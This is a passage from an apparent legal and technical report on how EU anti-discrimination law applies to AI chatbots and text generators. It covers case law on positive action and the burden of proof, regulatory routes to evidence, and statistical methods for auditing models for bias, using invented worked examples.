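The Court has set limits on positive action. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule that let the employer choose the man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that could favour a less qualified candidate. In *Badeck* (2000), the most useful of these cases for career advice, it accepted a rule in Hesse that reserved at least half the training places for women in trades where they were under-represented, partly because men could find training elsewhere. Wachter and colleagues read EU law as open to proportionate measures that remove some of a historically dominant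 group's advantage.

Most chatbots do not need such an exception. A careers service can tell its chatbot to mention technical and caring occupations to every user, which widens the choice for women without taking anything from men.

### A careers chatbot put through the test

The public careers service discussed earlier has a chatbot that suggests technical training to 42 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. If the service swaps the names on stored messages and the answers stay the same, the chatbot is responding to what people write. The claim is then for indirect discrimination, which the service may try to justify.

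Its aim is to give anyone free advice that suits them, at any hour and in many languages. This is a legitimate and specific aim, and the chatbot is a suitable way of pursuing it. The service then offers an explanation for the gap, which is that more men say they like technical work. It finds these figures:

| | Share of men | Men who get the suggestion | Share of women | Women who get the suggestion |
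|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who say they like technical work | 40% | 75% | 30% | 65% |
| Other users | 60% | 20% | 70% | 15% |

Following people's stated interests is part of giving suitable advice, so the service can justify the part of the gap that those interests explain. Wachter and colleagues argue that a factor which justifies a disparity should account for all of it, leaving no difference among people who are alike in that respect. If the chatbot treated women like men with the same interests, it would suggest technical training to 0.30 × 75 + 0.70 × 20 = 36.5 per cent of them. Interests therefore explain 5.5 of the 12 points and leave 6.5 unexplained. The service reviews the answers and finds that the chatbot gives narrower advice to people who write tentatively or ask about part-time hours, and that more women than men do both.

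The service now tests alternatives on the same messages and asks careers advisers to rate the answers. All the figures are invented.

| Version | Total gap | Gap not explained by interests | Answers rated sound | Cost per 1,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present chatbot | 12 points | 6.5 points | 88% | €20 |
| New instruction to offer everyone a range of fields | 8.5 points | 3 points | 88% | €20 |
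| New instruction and a different model | 6.5 points | 1 point | 89% | €30 |
| Adviser checks every answer | 6 points | 0.5 points | 94% | €2,700 |
| Equal rates for men and women by quota | 0 points | 5.5 points in women's favour | 81% | €20 |

The present chatbot fails the necessity step because the new instruction more than halves the unexplained gap at no extra cost and leaves the advice just as sound. The different model would remove most of the remaining gap for another €2,000 at 200,000 conversations a year, an expense the service can hardly refuse after *Hill*.

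The service need not have an adviser check every answer. That would cost about €540,000 a year and make users wait for office hours, so the service could no longer achieve its aim of giving instant advice. It can still let users book an appointment with a person.

The service should avoid the quota, because it would make the advice worse and let a user's sex decide the answer. *Kalanke* also makes an automatic preference hard to defend. *Badeck* concerned training places that the state offered, whereas a quota on suggestions would steer some women towards work they had shown no interest in.

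The remaining version has a new instruction and a different model. Women would still get the suggestion less often than men, mainly because fewer of them say they like technical work. A claimant could object that earlier discouragement shaped those interests, and she may well be right. But the chatbot now shows every user a range of occupations, and overriding what women say about themselves would treat them worse. A court would probably find this version justified.

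The woman who used the old chatbot would still win, because the Court asks whether less harmful means existed, and the service could have written the new instruction when it launched the chatbot.

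## Burden of proof and access to evidence

A court could judge the careers service because the service had measured its own gap and tested five versions of its chatbot. In a real dispute the service would hold those figures, and the woman's only evidence would be one polite conversation. Emre would have even less, since he has never seen the summary that lost him the interview. Their chances depend on how much they must prove and what they can get the other side to disclose.

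### The two stages

Under Article 8 of the Race Equality Directive, once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination (a prima facie case), the burden of proof shifts to the respondent. Ringelheim (2019) notes that the other equality directives use identical wording.

The rule covers both direct and indirect discrimination. A woman who can show that a chatbot gives women narrower career advice does not need to know at this stage whether it responds to their names or to the way they write.

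The claimant still has to prove her facts in the ordinary way, and suspicion is not enough. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman born in Nigeria had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 other jobs in the company. The UK Supreme Court held that he had to prove facts pointing to discrimination before Royal Mail had to explain the rejections.

Once the burden has shifted, the respondent can show that the claimant's figures are wrong or that the difference has nothing to do with a protected ground. In an indirect claim, it can also justify the practice. A company loses if its only answer is that nobody understands why the model behaves as it does.

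The rule does not apply in criminal trials, and member states need not apply it where the court itself investigates the facts. They may also adopt rules that favour claimants more.

### Opaque systems: *Danfoss*

The rule began as case law on pay. The Danish manufacturer Danfoss paid everyone in the same grade the same basic wage and added individual supplements for qualities such as flexibility and training. Employees could not tell how the company calculated the supplements. A trade union compared the wages of 157 workers and found that the men earned 6.85 per cent more on average than the women. In *Danfoss* (109/88, 1989), the Court of Justice held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency", and a woman shows that women earn less on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. Otherwise, women who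 could compare only averages would have had no effective way to enforce equal pay.

A language model is at least as opaque as the pay supplements in *Danfoss*. If Emre could show the eight-point gap in the logistics company's invitations, *Danfoss* suggests that the company would have to explain it.

The Court shifted the burden in Danfoss because workers had no other remedy, and that is equally true when the employer does not understand the system either. The company could object that Danfoss knew its criteria and could have published them, whereas nobody can publish a language model's reasons. But the company could still disclose the system prompt, the model version, the summaries and the list of people it invited.

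The harder condition for Emre to meet is the average. The Danish union could gather wage figures from its members, but rejected applicants do not know each other. Xenidis (2025), in *Legal Protection Against Algorithmic Discrimination in Europe*, a report for the Council of Europe, borrows the term "epistemic fragmentation" for this problem. Software that treats each person separately prevents people from comparing their experiences, and discrimination law depends on such comparisons.

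### Refusals to disclose: *Kelly* and *Meister*

Emre could ask the company for its figures. Patrick Kelly made a similar request after University College Dublin rejected him for a master's course in social work. He believed he was better qualified than the least qualified woman who got a place, and he wanted to see the other candidates' applications and scores. In *Kelly* (C-104/10, 2011), the Court held that the burden-of-proof rule did not entitle him to see them, but that a refusal must not undermine the rule's purpose. The national court must decide whether a refusal would do so, and must also consider the other candidates' right to confidentiality.

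*Meister* (C-415/10, 2012) gave more weight to an employer's refusal to disclose information. Galina Meister, a systems engineer born in Russia, applied to a German company for a job as a software developer. The company rejected her, advertised a similar job and rejected her again, without giving a reason either time. The Court of Justice held that she had no right to know whether the company had hired somebody else, but that its refusal to disclose anything could help to raise a presumption of discrimination. The national court could also consider that the company did not dispute her expertise and had never interviewed her. In 2013 Germany's Federal Labour Court nevertheless ruled against her because these circumstances did not point strongly enough to discrimination.

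A refusal is therefore a supporting fact, which would help Emre if he could already show that his qualifications matched the job and that the company used a model known to mark down people who write German as a second language. He need not prove the second point with the company's own data. In *Schuch-Ghannadan* (C-274/18, 2019), a case about fixed-term contracts for Austrian university staff, the Court held that a claimant does not have to produce statistics that are difficult for her to get. General labour market figures could be enough. Published research on a model might serve the same purpose if it covers the version and the task in dispute.

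Data protection law gives Emre more access to evidence than *Kelly* does. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask a company for the personal data it holds about them, which should include the summary of Emre's application. He could then see that it leaves out his two years on the night shift, but he would not see anyone else's summary.

A claimant may also be able to demand an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), which Xenidis describes, a telecoms company had refused a woman a mobile phone contract of €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit company cited trade secrets and disclosed little more than her score. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation she could understand, and that neither a complex formula nor a list of every step would be enough. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed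 the result might be. For a language model, the equivalent would be for the company itself to run two prompts that differ in one detail and compare the outputs.

This right covers decisions that software makes alone, but a recruiter is involved at the logistics company. In *SCHUFA* (2023), the Court treated a credit score as an automated decision because lenders relied heavily on it. A recruiter who interviews whoever the summary praises relies on it much like those lenders relied on the score. However, a summary contains reasons that the recruiter can weigh, so a court might distinguish it from a score.

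### Paired prompts as a staged test

A user of a public chatbot can create evidence without the company's help, by sending the same message under the names Thomas and Anna. The closest precedents are staged tests of landlords and nightclubs, and countries differ in how they treat them. France's highest court accepted such a test of nightclubs as evidence in a criminal case in 2002, and Parliament wrote the method into the criminal code in 2006. In January 2026 Germany's Federal Court of Justice upheld an award of €3,000 against an estate agent. The agent had refused viewings to a woman with a Pakistani name, then offered them when she sent the same details under German names.

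A few requests can be persuasive evidence against an estate agent, because an agent with viewings to offer does not normally decide at random, whereas a language model's answers are partly random. With the earlier fifteen-point gap between Thomas and Anna, a single pair of answers would recommend a management post to Thomas but not to Anna 33 per cent of the time. A chatbot that recommended management posts to each of them in half of its answers would still produce that result 25 per cent of the time. One pair of screenshots should therefore not shift the burden of proof, but a large set of repeated answers could.

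A set of prompts that differ only in a name would be better evidence than most staged tests, because the company can repeat the experiment on the same version if it has kept it. The objection that real users write differently does little to explain why changing the name changes the advice. A stronger objection would be that the test used an old version, or a developer interface without the instructions that ordinary users' conversations include.

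However, the tester may not be the right claimant. In *Kratzer* (C-423/15, 2016), the Court held that a man who applied for a job only to claim compensation was not seeking employment, so the directives did not protect him. The same objection could be made to a tester who sends 2,000 messages to a chatbot without wanting career advice. It does not apply to the woman who sent the real message, and she can use the tester's results. An equality body may also be able to sue, since the Court accepted in *Feryn* that national law may let such a body do so without a victim.

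Emre can make little use of paired prompts on his own, because the logistics company's summariser is not open to the public. He would need a court or an equality body to run his application through it.

### The Dutch and French decisions on Meta

Two decisions on Facebook's job advertisements show how outside tests can shift the burden of proof. Both concern software that the public cannot inspect, though neither involves generated text.

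The campaign group Global Witness posted real job advertisements in several countries and left Facebook's software to choose who saw them. Global Witness reports that in its British test, which did not target either sex, men made up 96 per cent of the people who saw an advertisement for mechanics, and women made up 95 per cent of those who saw one for nursery nurses. The group obtained the data from Facebook's Ad Manager, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU CSOs file 4 complaints against Meta for alleged gender discrimination*.

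Global Witness and the Dutch women's rights foundation Bureau Clara Wichmann took their results to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that men accounted for 90.9 per cent of views of advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, and women for 78.6 per cent of views of advertisements for stereotypically female jobs. Facebook's owner, Meta, acknowledged that its algorithm may use data on gender, and did not refute that this could promote stereotyping.

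On 18 February 2025 the institute found that Meta had engaged in prohibited indirect discrimination. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, reports that the institute treated showing people job advertisements as a service. The institute found that the tests raised a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. It also found that Meta had a duty of care to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract such stereotyping, and had not shown that it did so.

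The French Defender of Rights, an independent authority that handles discrimination complaints, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. NDTV's *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* reports that the Defender recommended measures to make job advertisements non-discriminatory and gave Meta three months to report on them. Meta disagreed with the decision and said it was assessing its options.

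The Defender also found that the system treats users differently because of their gender, but classified the practice as indirect discrimination. A court following the reasoning in *Dekker* and *CHEZ* might have classified it as direct discrimination, which would have been worse for Meta.

Neither decision binds Meta. The French authority can follow an ignored recommendation with an injunction and then publish a special report naming the company, as the Défenseur des droits' *Rapport annuel d'activité 2025* explains. It can also send its analysis to a court hearing a claim, and did so in 120 cases in 2025. An applicant who sued Meta could use both findings as evidence.

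The reasoning would apply fairly easily to a careers chatbot. A chatbot is also a service, its owner controls the only complete records, and an outside group can measure what it does. The main difference is that Ad Manager counts men and women automatically, while somebody has to read a chatbot's answers and decide which of them contain a recommendation. The company can dispute each of those judgements.

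A respondent that keeps good records can win at the second stage. Robin Pocornie, a Black student at the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, complained that the university's exam software had trouble detecting her face. In December 2022 the Dutch institute found enough evidence for a presumption of indirect discrimination. The university then produced an analysis of the software's log data, and in October 2023 the institute accepted that her difficulties had not resulted from her skin colour. A logistics company that had deleted its prompts and summaries could not defend itself this way.

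### Disclosure during a lawsuit

Documents may also emerge during a case. French organisations are challenging the software that the national family benefits agency, CNAF, uses to choose which recipients to investigate. They argue that it discriminates against women and disabled people, among others. Their case is before the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, and they want it to refer questions to the Court of Justice.

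La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026), a statement by one of the claimants, says that CNAF had refused to disclose the source code of the algorithm in use but published its current code on 15 January 2026. In December, the claimants had given the court a 2025 internal study that they say recognised the discriminatory effects. La Quadrature du Net told the court that, five days after publishing the code, CNAF filed a brief that still defended keeping the code secret and did not mention the new version's release. CNAF says it designed the new model with the risk of discrimination in mind and left out the most sensitive or contested variables.

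The internal study is probably more useful to the claimants than the code. Code for a scoring formula at least shows which facts raise the score, but a language model contains no such formula for a judge to read. A claimant suing a chatbot company should first ask for its test results, the complaints it has received and its system prompts.

Xenidis found in December 2025 that there were still very few cases about algorithmic discrimination, and that claimants often based them on data protection law instead of equality law. In some countries, judges also demand a lot of evidence before they shift the burden of proof.

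The EU's proposed AI liability directive, which the Commission withdrew in 2025, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a company refused, the court would have presumed that the company had breached its duties.

### Evidence through public bodies

Claimants who cannot obtain evidence themselves may benefit from evidence that public authorities can demand. The table shows the status of the main routes to evidence in December 2026.

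| Source | Who obtains the evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry by an equality body | The equality body | Member states had until June 2026 to adapt their laws |
| AI Act files on high-risk systems | Regulators and designated rights bodies | Duties begin on 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act files on general-purpose models | Mainly the EU's AI Office | In force |
| Digital Services Act risk assessments | The European Commission and national regulators, later the public | Duties for ChatGPT begin around the end of 2026 |

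Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 set minimum standards for equality bodies. Member states must give these bodies effective access to the information they need to establish whether discrimination has occurred, and must allow them to submit observations to a court. The preambles to both directives call for equality bodies to have the staff and technical resources to assess automated systems.

If national law implements these powers properly, an equality body could obtain all 600 of the logistics company's summaries and the list of invitations, which would solve Emre's main problem. But the body has to know the system exists. Xenidis reports that equality bodies often learn about algorithms from journalists, campaign groups or informal contacts. Public authorities in Finland must answer information requests from the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman, while authorities elsewhere sometimes leave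 requests unanswered. Xenidis also argues that these powers should cover software that only assists a human decision-maker, which is how most organisations use it.

### The AI Act's documents

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep technical documentation and manage risks, and requires deployers to keep logs. Systems that analyse and filter job applications are high-risk, so the logistics company's summariser would probably qualify. The company might argue that the tool is exempt because it only prepares the recruiter's work, but that exemption can apply only if the system doesn't profile people.

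Under Article 77, equality bodies that a member state has designated can request the documentation. Xenidis adds that regulators must inform these bodies of serious incidents, which include breaches of equality law. An applicant can also complain to the regulator, but the regulator does not have to investigate.

These documents are not yet available as evidence. The duties for recruitment systems were due to start in August 2026, but amendments that year postponed them to December 2027. Emre cannot rely on these duties if he applied in January 2026, and a company that keeps no logs today does not breach this part of the Act.

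A public careers chatbot may fall outside these rules because it advises people and does not decide who gets a job or a training place. In that case, the Act would apply only to the general model underneath. The model's provider must describe, where applicable, how it looked for identifiable biases in the training data, but gives that description to the AI Office on request, not to users.

Some deployers will also have to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they use it. This duty applies mainly to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. A council that uses AI to summarise care notes might have to do this if its system is high-risk, but the logistics company would not.

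The European Commission has published a method for these assessments, written for researchers who apply for EU funding. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes the method, which Alessandro Mantelero set out in a May 2026 note for the Commission's research ethics team. The note states that it is not official EU guidance. Assessors rate the risk to each right as low, medium, high or very high, based on how likely and serious the harm is, how many people it could affect and how hard it would be to repair. The note rejects numerical scores, and assessors may not average a serious risk to one right against small risks to others.

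Rating a system's risk to equality as "medium" or "high" is a sensible way to decide whether to launch it, but the rating would be weak evidence in court. A judge could not tell from a "medium" rating whether the summaries disadvantaged applicants of foreign origin by one point or eight. The rating would be more useful to a claimant as evidence that the deployer knew of the risk, since a council that had rated it high and then tested nothing would struggle to justify its practice.

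### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, ChatGPT became the first AI chatbot to face these duties (AFP, *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules*, 2026). Xenidis explains that Articles 34 and 35 require such services to assess and reduce systemic risks, including discrimination.

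The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company. OpenAI must then assess the risks every year, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on both. The first platforms under these rules published their reports about 19 months after designation, so the public may not see OpenAI's before 2028. In the meantime, researchers approved by a national regulator can request data to study systemic risks. They could examine how a chatbot answers large numbers of real users, which outsiders cannot do with paired-prompt tests.

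The Act refers to discrimination under the EU Charter, which lists more grounds than the directives do. OpenAI's assessment should therefore consider whether ChatGPT gives worse answers to Muslim or disabled customers, although neither group could sue over a service under the directives. But OpenAI writes the assessment itself and can give broad descriptions instead of figures.

### Sensitive data and the search for bias

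To find the gap in its invitations, the logistics company has to know which applicants are of foreign origin. Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits companies from processing data that reveal ethnic origin, religion, health or sexual orientation. This affects four of the six protected grounds, if disability counts as health data. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, so a company doesn't have the same excuse for not comparing its treatment of men and women.

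Guessing origin from names does not avoid the prohibition. In *OT* (C-184/20, 2022), a case about a Lithuanian anti-corruption law, the Court held that data count as sensitive even if they reveal sensitive facts only indirectly, such as a partner's name that discloses a person's sexual orientation. Wrong guesses can also make a disparity look smaller. Suppose a program correctly identifies 160 of the 200 applicants of foreign origin but wrongly includes 20 of the other 400. If the real invitation rates are 12 per cent for applicants of foreign origin and 20 per cent for the others, the measured rates will be about 13 and 19 per cent, and the gap will shrink from eight points to about six.

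Paired prompts largely avoid the conflict because Thomas and Anna are invented and have no privacy to protect. A company can test for direct discrimination on any ground without asking anyone about religion or origin. But it needs data on real people to find the gaps that come from how they write or what they mention. Some of that data can be obtained lawfully, because the GDPR allows processing with explicit consent or when it is necessary for legal claims. Emre's lawyers could ask other rejected applicants to share their origin and summaries, although those who agree may not be typical.

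National rules can be stricter. France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may use objective facts such as birthplace, but may not be based on ethnic or racial origin. Both a French company and a person suing it would therefore find it harder to document an ethnic gap than a sex gap.

As adopted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act made an exception that let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers had to show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. They also had to restrict access to the sensitive data, keep them from other parties, and delete them once they had corrected the bias.

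In that form, the exception would not have covered the logistics company, which is a deployer, or the provider of a careers chatbot that is not high-risk. The 2026 amendments grew out of a November 2025 Commission proposal to move the exception to a new Article 4a and extend it to deployers and to other AI systems and models. Opponents worried that companies would collect data on religion and origin in the name of fairness and keep them. The extension matters for equality law because the deployer is usually the respondent and has the real applications.

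Even a wide exception only permits a company to measure. The Dutch decision on Meta goes further and holds a company responsible if it never looked for stereotyping. A respondent need not hold sensitive data to defend itself, however. In *Accept*, the Court held that the football club could rebut the presumption without proving that it had hired gay players, because such proof could violate players' privacy. It could, for example, point to an equal treatment policy instead. That defence suits an employer accused over a statement. But a policy would hardly rebut figures showing that a model's summaries favour one group, so the logistics company would need figures of its own.

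## Audit evidence: what a test of a text generator has to show

A claimant needs figures to raise a presumption of discrimination, and a company needs them to rebut it. An auditor can obtain them for a text generator by sending it many prompts and comparing the answers. The audit's design should follow the elements of the legal test, because a court will ask which practice the auditor tested, whom the auditor compared, what loss the auditor measured and whether a fairer alternative existed. This section mainly uses the example of the public careers service whose chatbot suggests technical training to 42 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women.

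### The system that people use

The practice under challenge is usually an organisation's use of a model, so the auditor has to test the model version, system prompt, temperature and surrounding software that the organisation uses, and record the date of the test.

These settings can make a large difference. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, gave 17 models the same written cases of patients in pain, some of them with more than one setting. One model recommended the higher dose of an opioid painkiller for a White man in 6 per cent of its answers, and another did so in 93 per cent. A copy of Google's Gemma 3 run by a commercial service recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often than a compressed copy on the researchers' own computer, though the two also differed in software and prompt format. A hospital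 that had tested one copy would therefore know little about the other. By comparison, no group of patients differed from White men by more than about ten points on the same cases.

Users also change how a system behaves, as two of the four case studies in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* illustrate. In one, the researchers asked several chatbots provocative questions about gay people, either at the start of a conversation or after a few harmless exchanges about mathematics or health. Google's Gemma-2-2B gave more toxic answers than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the question came first, but fewer when it came later. In the other, they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion 3 for pictures of women and varied a setting that users can adjust. At the lowest value, a classifier rated the pictures about equally sexualised for four ethnic groups. At higher values, it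 rated pictures of Latina women as far more sexualised than those of the other groups. A careers service should therefore test whole conversations as well as opening questions, and every setting that its users can change.

The form of the request can also affect an audit's results. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, had four models assess 210 résumés for 14 jobs in six ways, including pass-or-fail decisions, scores and comparisons. Scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail decisions did. When a model compared two résumés, its choice depended significantly on the order it saw them in. Emre's logistics company uses its model to write summaries, so an auditor who asked that model for scores would be testing a different practice.

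### Messages from real use

The best prompts are real messages from users. The careers service can draw a random sample from its records, send the messages unchanged to measure the total gap, and send them again with the names swapped to look for direct discrimination. An outsider without access to the records could ask job centres or volunteers for messages.

Invented prompts are easier to produce, but they contain only what the tester thought of. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues object in *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) that ready-made templates often bear little resemblance to real use and give only a snapshot of a system that keeps changing.

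A badly chosen prompt can also make a gap impossible to find. In a pilot, Young and Matthews asked four models to assess pain in cases that included the patient's own rating, such as nine out of ten. Two models repeated the patient's number every time, and the other two did so in 61 and 83 per cent of answers. The researchers removed the ratings because a model that copies a number makes no assessment that could be biased. Similarly, a careers audit would find no gap if every message asked how to become an electrician, because the user would already have chosen a career.

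### Several signals for each group

To compare groups, the auditor needs messages that signal which group the user belongs to. Auditors usually use a name, but the same group may look well treated with one signal and badly treated with another.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary and legal advice to measure how different signals of a user's race shifted models' answers to the same questions. They indicated that a user was Black or White through first names, earlier conversations or an explicit label, and also translated the questions into African American English. Different lists of names produced almost identical shifts, with a correlation of 0.99, but the shifts produced by dialect had a correlation of only about 0.49 with those produced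 by the other signals. In legal advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.2, some signals led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

Testing only one name per group is also unreliable. In the pain study, Gemma 3 seemed to rate the pain of every other group slightly higher than that of White men. The difference came almost entirely from one of the two White men's names, Greg Baker, whose pain the model rated lower than that of any of the other 15 patients. The difference nearly vanished when the other groups were compared with the second name, Todd Walsh. With one name per group, Young and Matthews might have mistaken the model's response to a single name for a bias against White men.

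The auditor should use several names per group and at least one other signal of group membership, such as dialect. They should choose signals that occur in real messages and report the results for each separately. Averaging the results for names and dialect could hide worse treatment of messages written in dialect, which might support a separate claim.

### An outcome that corresponds to a loss

The audit must measure something that people are worse off without. Technical measures of text quality often don't, as another case study in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* shows. The researchers generated 250 résumés for social workers and made four copies of each, one each with a name typical of White, Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans. Five small models summarised them. The researchers first scored the summaries with ROUGE, a common measure of how many words a summary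 shares with a reference text. Each model scored almost equally for all four groups, and Meta's Llama-2-7B scored best overall, so a company could have chosen it and reported that it was fair.

Another language model then read the summaries as a hiring manager. With Llama-2-7B's summaries, it invited White candidates about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones, although the résumés were identical. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the gap was below two points. One pair from a third model, Qwen-2, shows why ROUGE scores did not reveal the problem. The hiring model invited only "John Harris" to an interview, although the summary for "Diego Hernandez" had the higher ROUGE score. The Hernandez summary was about a quarter shorter and, unlike the one for Harris, did not call the applicant compassionate.

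The manager was a simulation and the models are now old, so the five-point result is weak evidence about real hiring. A company could repeat the experiment with its own recruiters, who would read the summaries without knowing about the test. In Emre's case, the auditor could record whether each summary mentions the applicant's supervisory experience and whether the recruiter invites the applicant. For the careers service, the auditor could record whether the answer suggests technical training.

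### Scoring free text

Before anybody sees the answers, the auditor should write down what counts as such a suggestion. The rule might be, for example, that naming a specific technical course or apprenticeship counts but a general remark about "practical work" does not. The auditor then has to remove names and gendered words from the answers, because the raters' own stereotypes could affect their scores. Two people score a sample independently, without knowing the user's sex.

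Raters may agree by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two raters each find a suggestion in 36 per cent of answers, they would agree on about 54 per cent of answers by chance. If they actually agree on 90 per cent, κ is (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.78, where 1 means perfect agreement.

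Human rating is slow. At two minutes per answer, two raters would each need 61 hours to score 1,830 answers, so many auditors have a second language model do the scoring. *BiasLab* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used a model to classify 43,200 responses to statements about work. A different model reclassified 600 of them and agreed with the first on 96.3 per cent (κ = 0.94). This is weaker evidence than it looks, because two language models may make the same mistakes and no human raters checked the sample. An auditor who uses a model judge should first compare it with human raters on a few hundred answers, separately for each group.

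The separate comparison matters because some errors shrink a gap and others create one. Suppose the judge is wrong about one answer in ten, regardless of the user's sex. The rates of 42 and 30 per cent then become 43.6 and 34 per cent, and the gap shrinks from 12 points to 9.6. Now suppose the chatbot suggests training to both sexes at the same rate, 42 per cent, but phrases its suggestions to women more gently, so the judge misses one in five of them. The audit then reports 42 per cent for men and about 34 for women, although the true rates are equal.

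### How many answers an audit needs

The number of answers depends on the size of the gap that the auditor wants to be able to find. The usual convention accepts a 5 per cent risk of reporting a gap where none exists and requires an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one, which statisticians call 80 per cent power. The number of independent answers per group is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

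where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, 1.96 reflects the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 the 80 per cent power. For 42 and 30 per cent, this gives 7.84 × 0.4536 / 0.0144, or about 250. With only 100 answers per group, the audit would miss the 12-point gap more often than it found it.

Answers to the same prompt are not independent. If a user writes that she loves repairing bicycles, most of the answers will suggest technical work, so ten answers to her message contain less information than one answer to each of ten different messages. With m answers per prompt and a correlation of ρ between them, the auditor multiplies the required sample size n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For ten answers and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7.

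| Rates to distinguish | Independent answers per group | Ten answers per prompt, correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 42% and 30% | 250 | 915, from about 92 prompts |
| 33% and 30% | 3,760 | 13,900, from about 1,390 prompts |

Repeating prompts cannot make up for having too few different messages. With a correlation of 0.3, the audit needs at least 75 different messages per group to detect the 12-point gap, even with a thousand answers to each. Young and Matthews had this problem with six of their cases. If a test treats each case as one observation, six cases cannot produce a p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance) below 0.031, which was too high to be significant after the corrections they applied.

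These numbers apply to separate samples of men's and women's messages. If the auditor sends the same messages under both names, differences between messages largely cancel out and fewer answers may be enough. Generating the text is cheap in either case. At the price assumed for the careers service's earlier tests, 1,830 answers would cost about €18, and Young and Matthews paid less than $15 for the commercial services they used.

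Auditors can also reduce the number of prompts they need by choosing them carefully. Hartmann and colleagues developed a method that sends the prompts most likely to narrow the uncertainty about a gap. On a collection of online comments, it needed an average of 144 queries to reach the precision that ordinary sampling reached with 5,956. But the method audits systems that score texts with known correct labels, so an auditor can't apply it directly to career advice.

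### The noise floor

A chatbot may give Thomas and Anna different answers simply because its answers vary for all users. The noise floor is the rate at which answers change when nothing relevant has changed.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured the floor for AI agents that make clinical decisions, meaning how often an agent's decisions differ between runs on identical input. They ran one agent ten times on each of 16 invented cases and compared every pair of runs. Its decisions differed in 8.7 per cent of the comparisons, from 2.2 per cent for transfers to intensive care to 17.9 per cent for caution about controlled drugs. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5 to 23.7 per cent. Setting the temperature to zero removed the variation in three of four models on the researchers' own computer, but the decisions of a company-hosted model still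 varied. The auditor therefore has to measure the floor on the system under test, at its normal settings.

Comparing the floor with the rate at which answers differ between groups is less informative than it seems. For a yes-or-no outcome, Bellibatlu and colleagues show that

rate of differing answers = average noise floor of the two groups + (gap)²

Suppose that every man's message has a 42 per cent chance of producing the suggestion and every woman's a 30 per cent chance. The average floor, the rate at which answers to two people of the same sex differ, is then 45.4 per cent, while answers to a man and a woman differ in 46.8 per cent of pairs. The 12-point gap adds only 1.4 points to the rate of difference, which an auditor could easily dismiss as noise.

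The solution is to count how many differences go each way. Of 250 such pairs, only the man gets the suggestion in about 74 and only the woman in about 44. If sex made no difference, the two numbers would be roughly equal, and a split this uneven would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred audits.

Rewording a prompt can also change the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's sex in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 per cent of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer to 14.1 per cent. They then reanalysed an earlier study that had reported bias in medical advice, using harmless rewording as the baseline, and only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. The same method still detected a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

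A company could use such a baseline to show that its system reacts to any change of wording. That is a good response to a claimant who has only counted changed answers, but not to one who shows that the changes mostly favour men.

### Many comparisons

An auditor who makes 36 independent comparisons at the 5 per cent level has an 84 per cent chance of finding at least one significant difference even if there are no real differences. The analysis has to correct for this. The simplest method divides 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, so each of the 36 would need a p-value below 0.14 per cent. Holm's method applies that limit only to the smallest p-value and a slightly looser one to each that follows, until one fails. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings, rather than the chance of any false alarm.

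Correcting for multiple comparisons makes real gaps harder to find. With 20 comparisons and the simplest correction method, the auditor of the careers chatbot needs about 470 independent answers per group instead of 250. A company could exploit this by hiding the one comparison that matters among a thousand others. The auditor should therefore name the main comparison before collecting answers, and report how many others they ran.

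### Alternatives on the same messages

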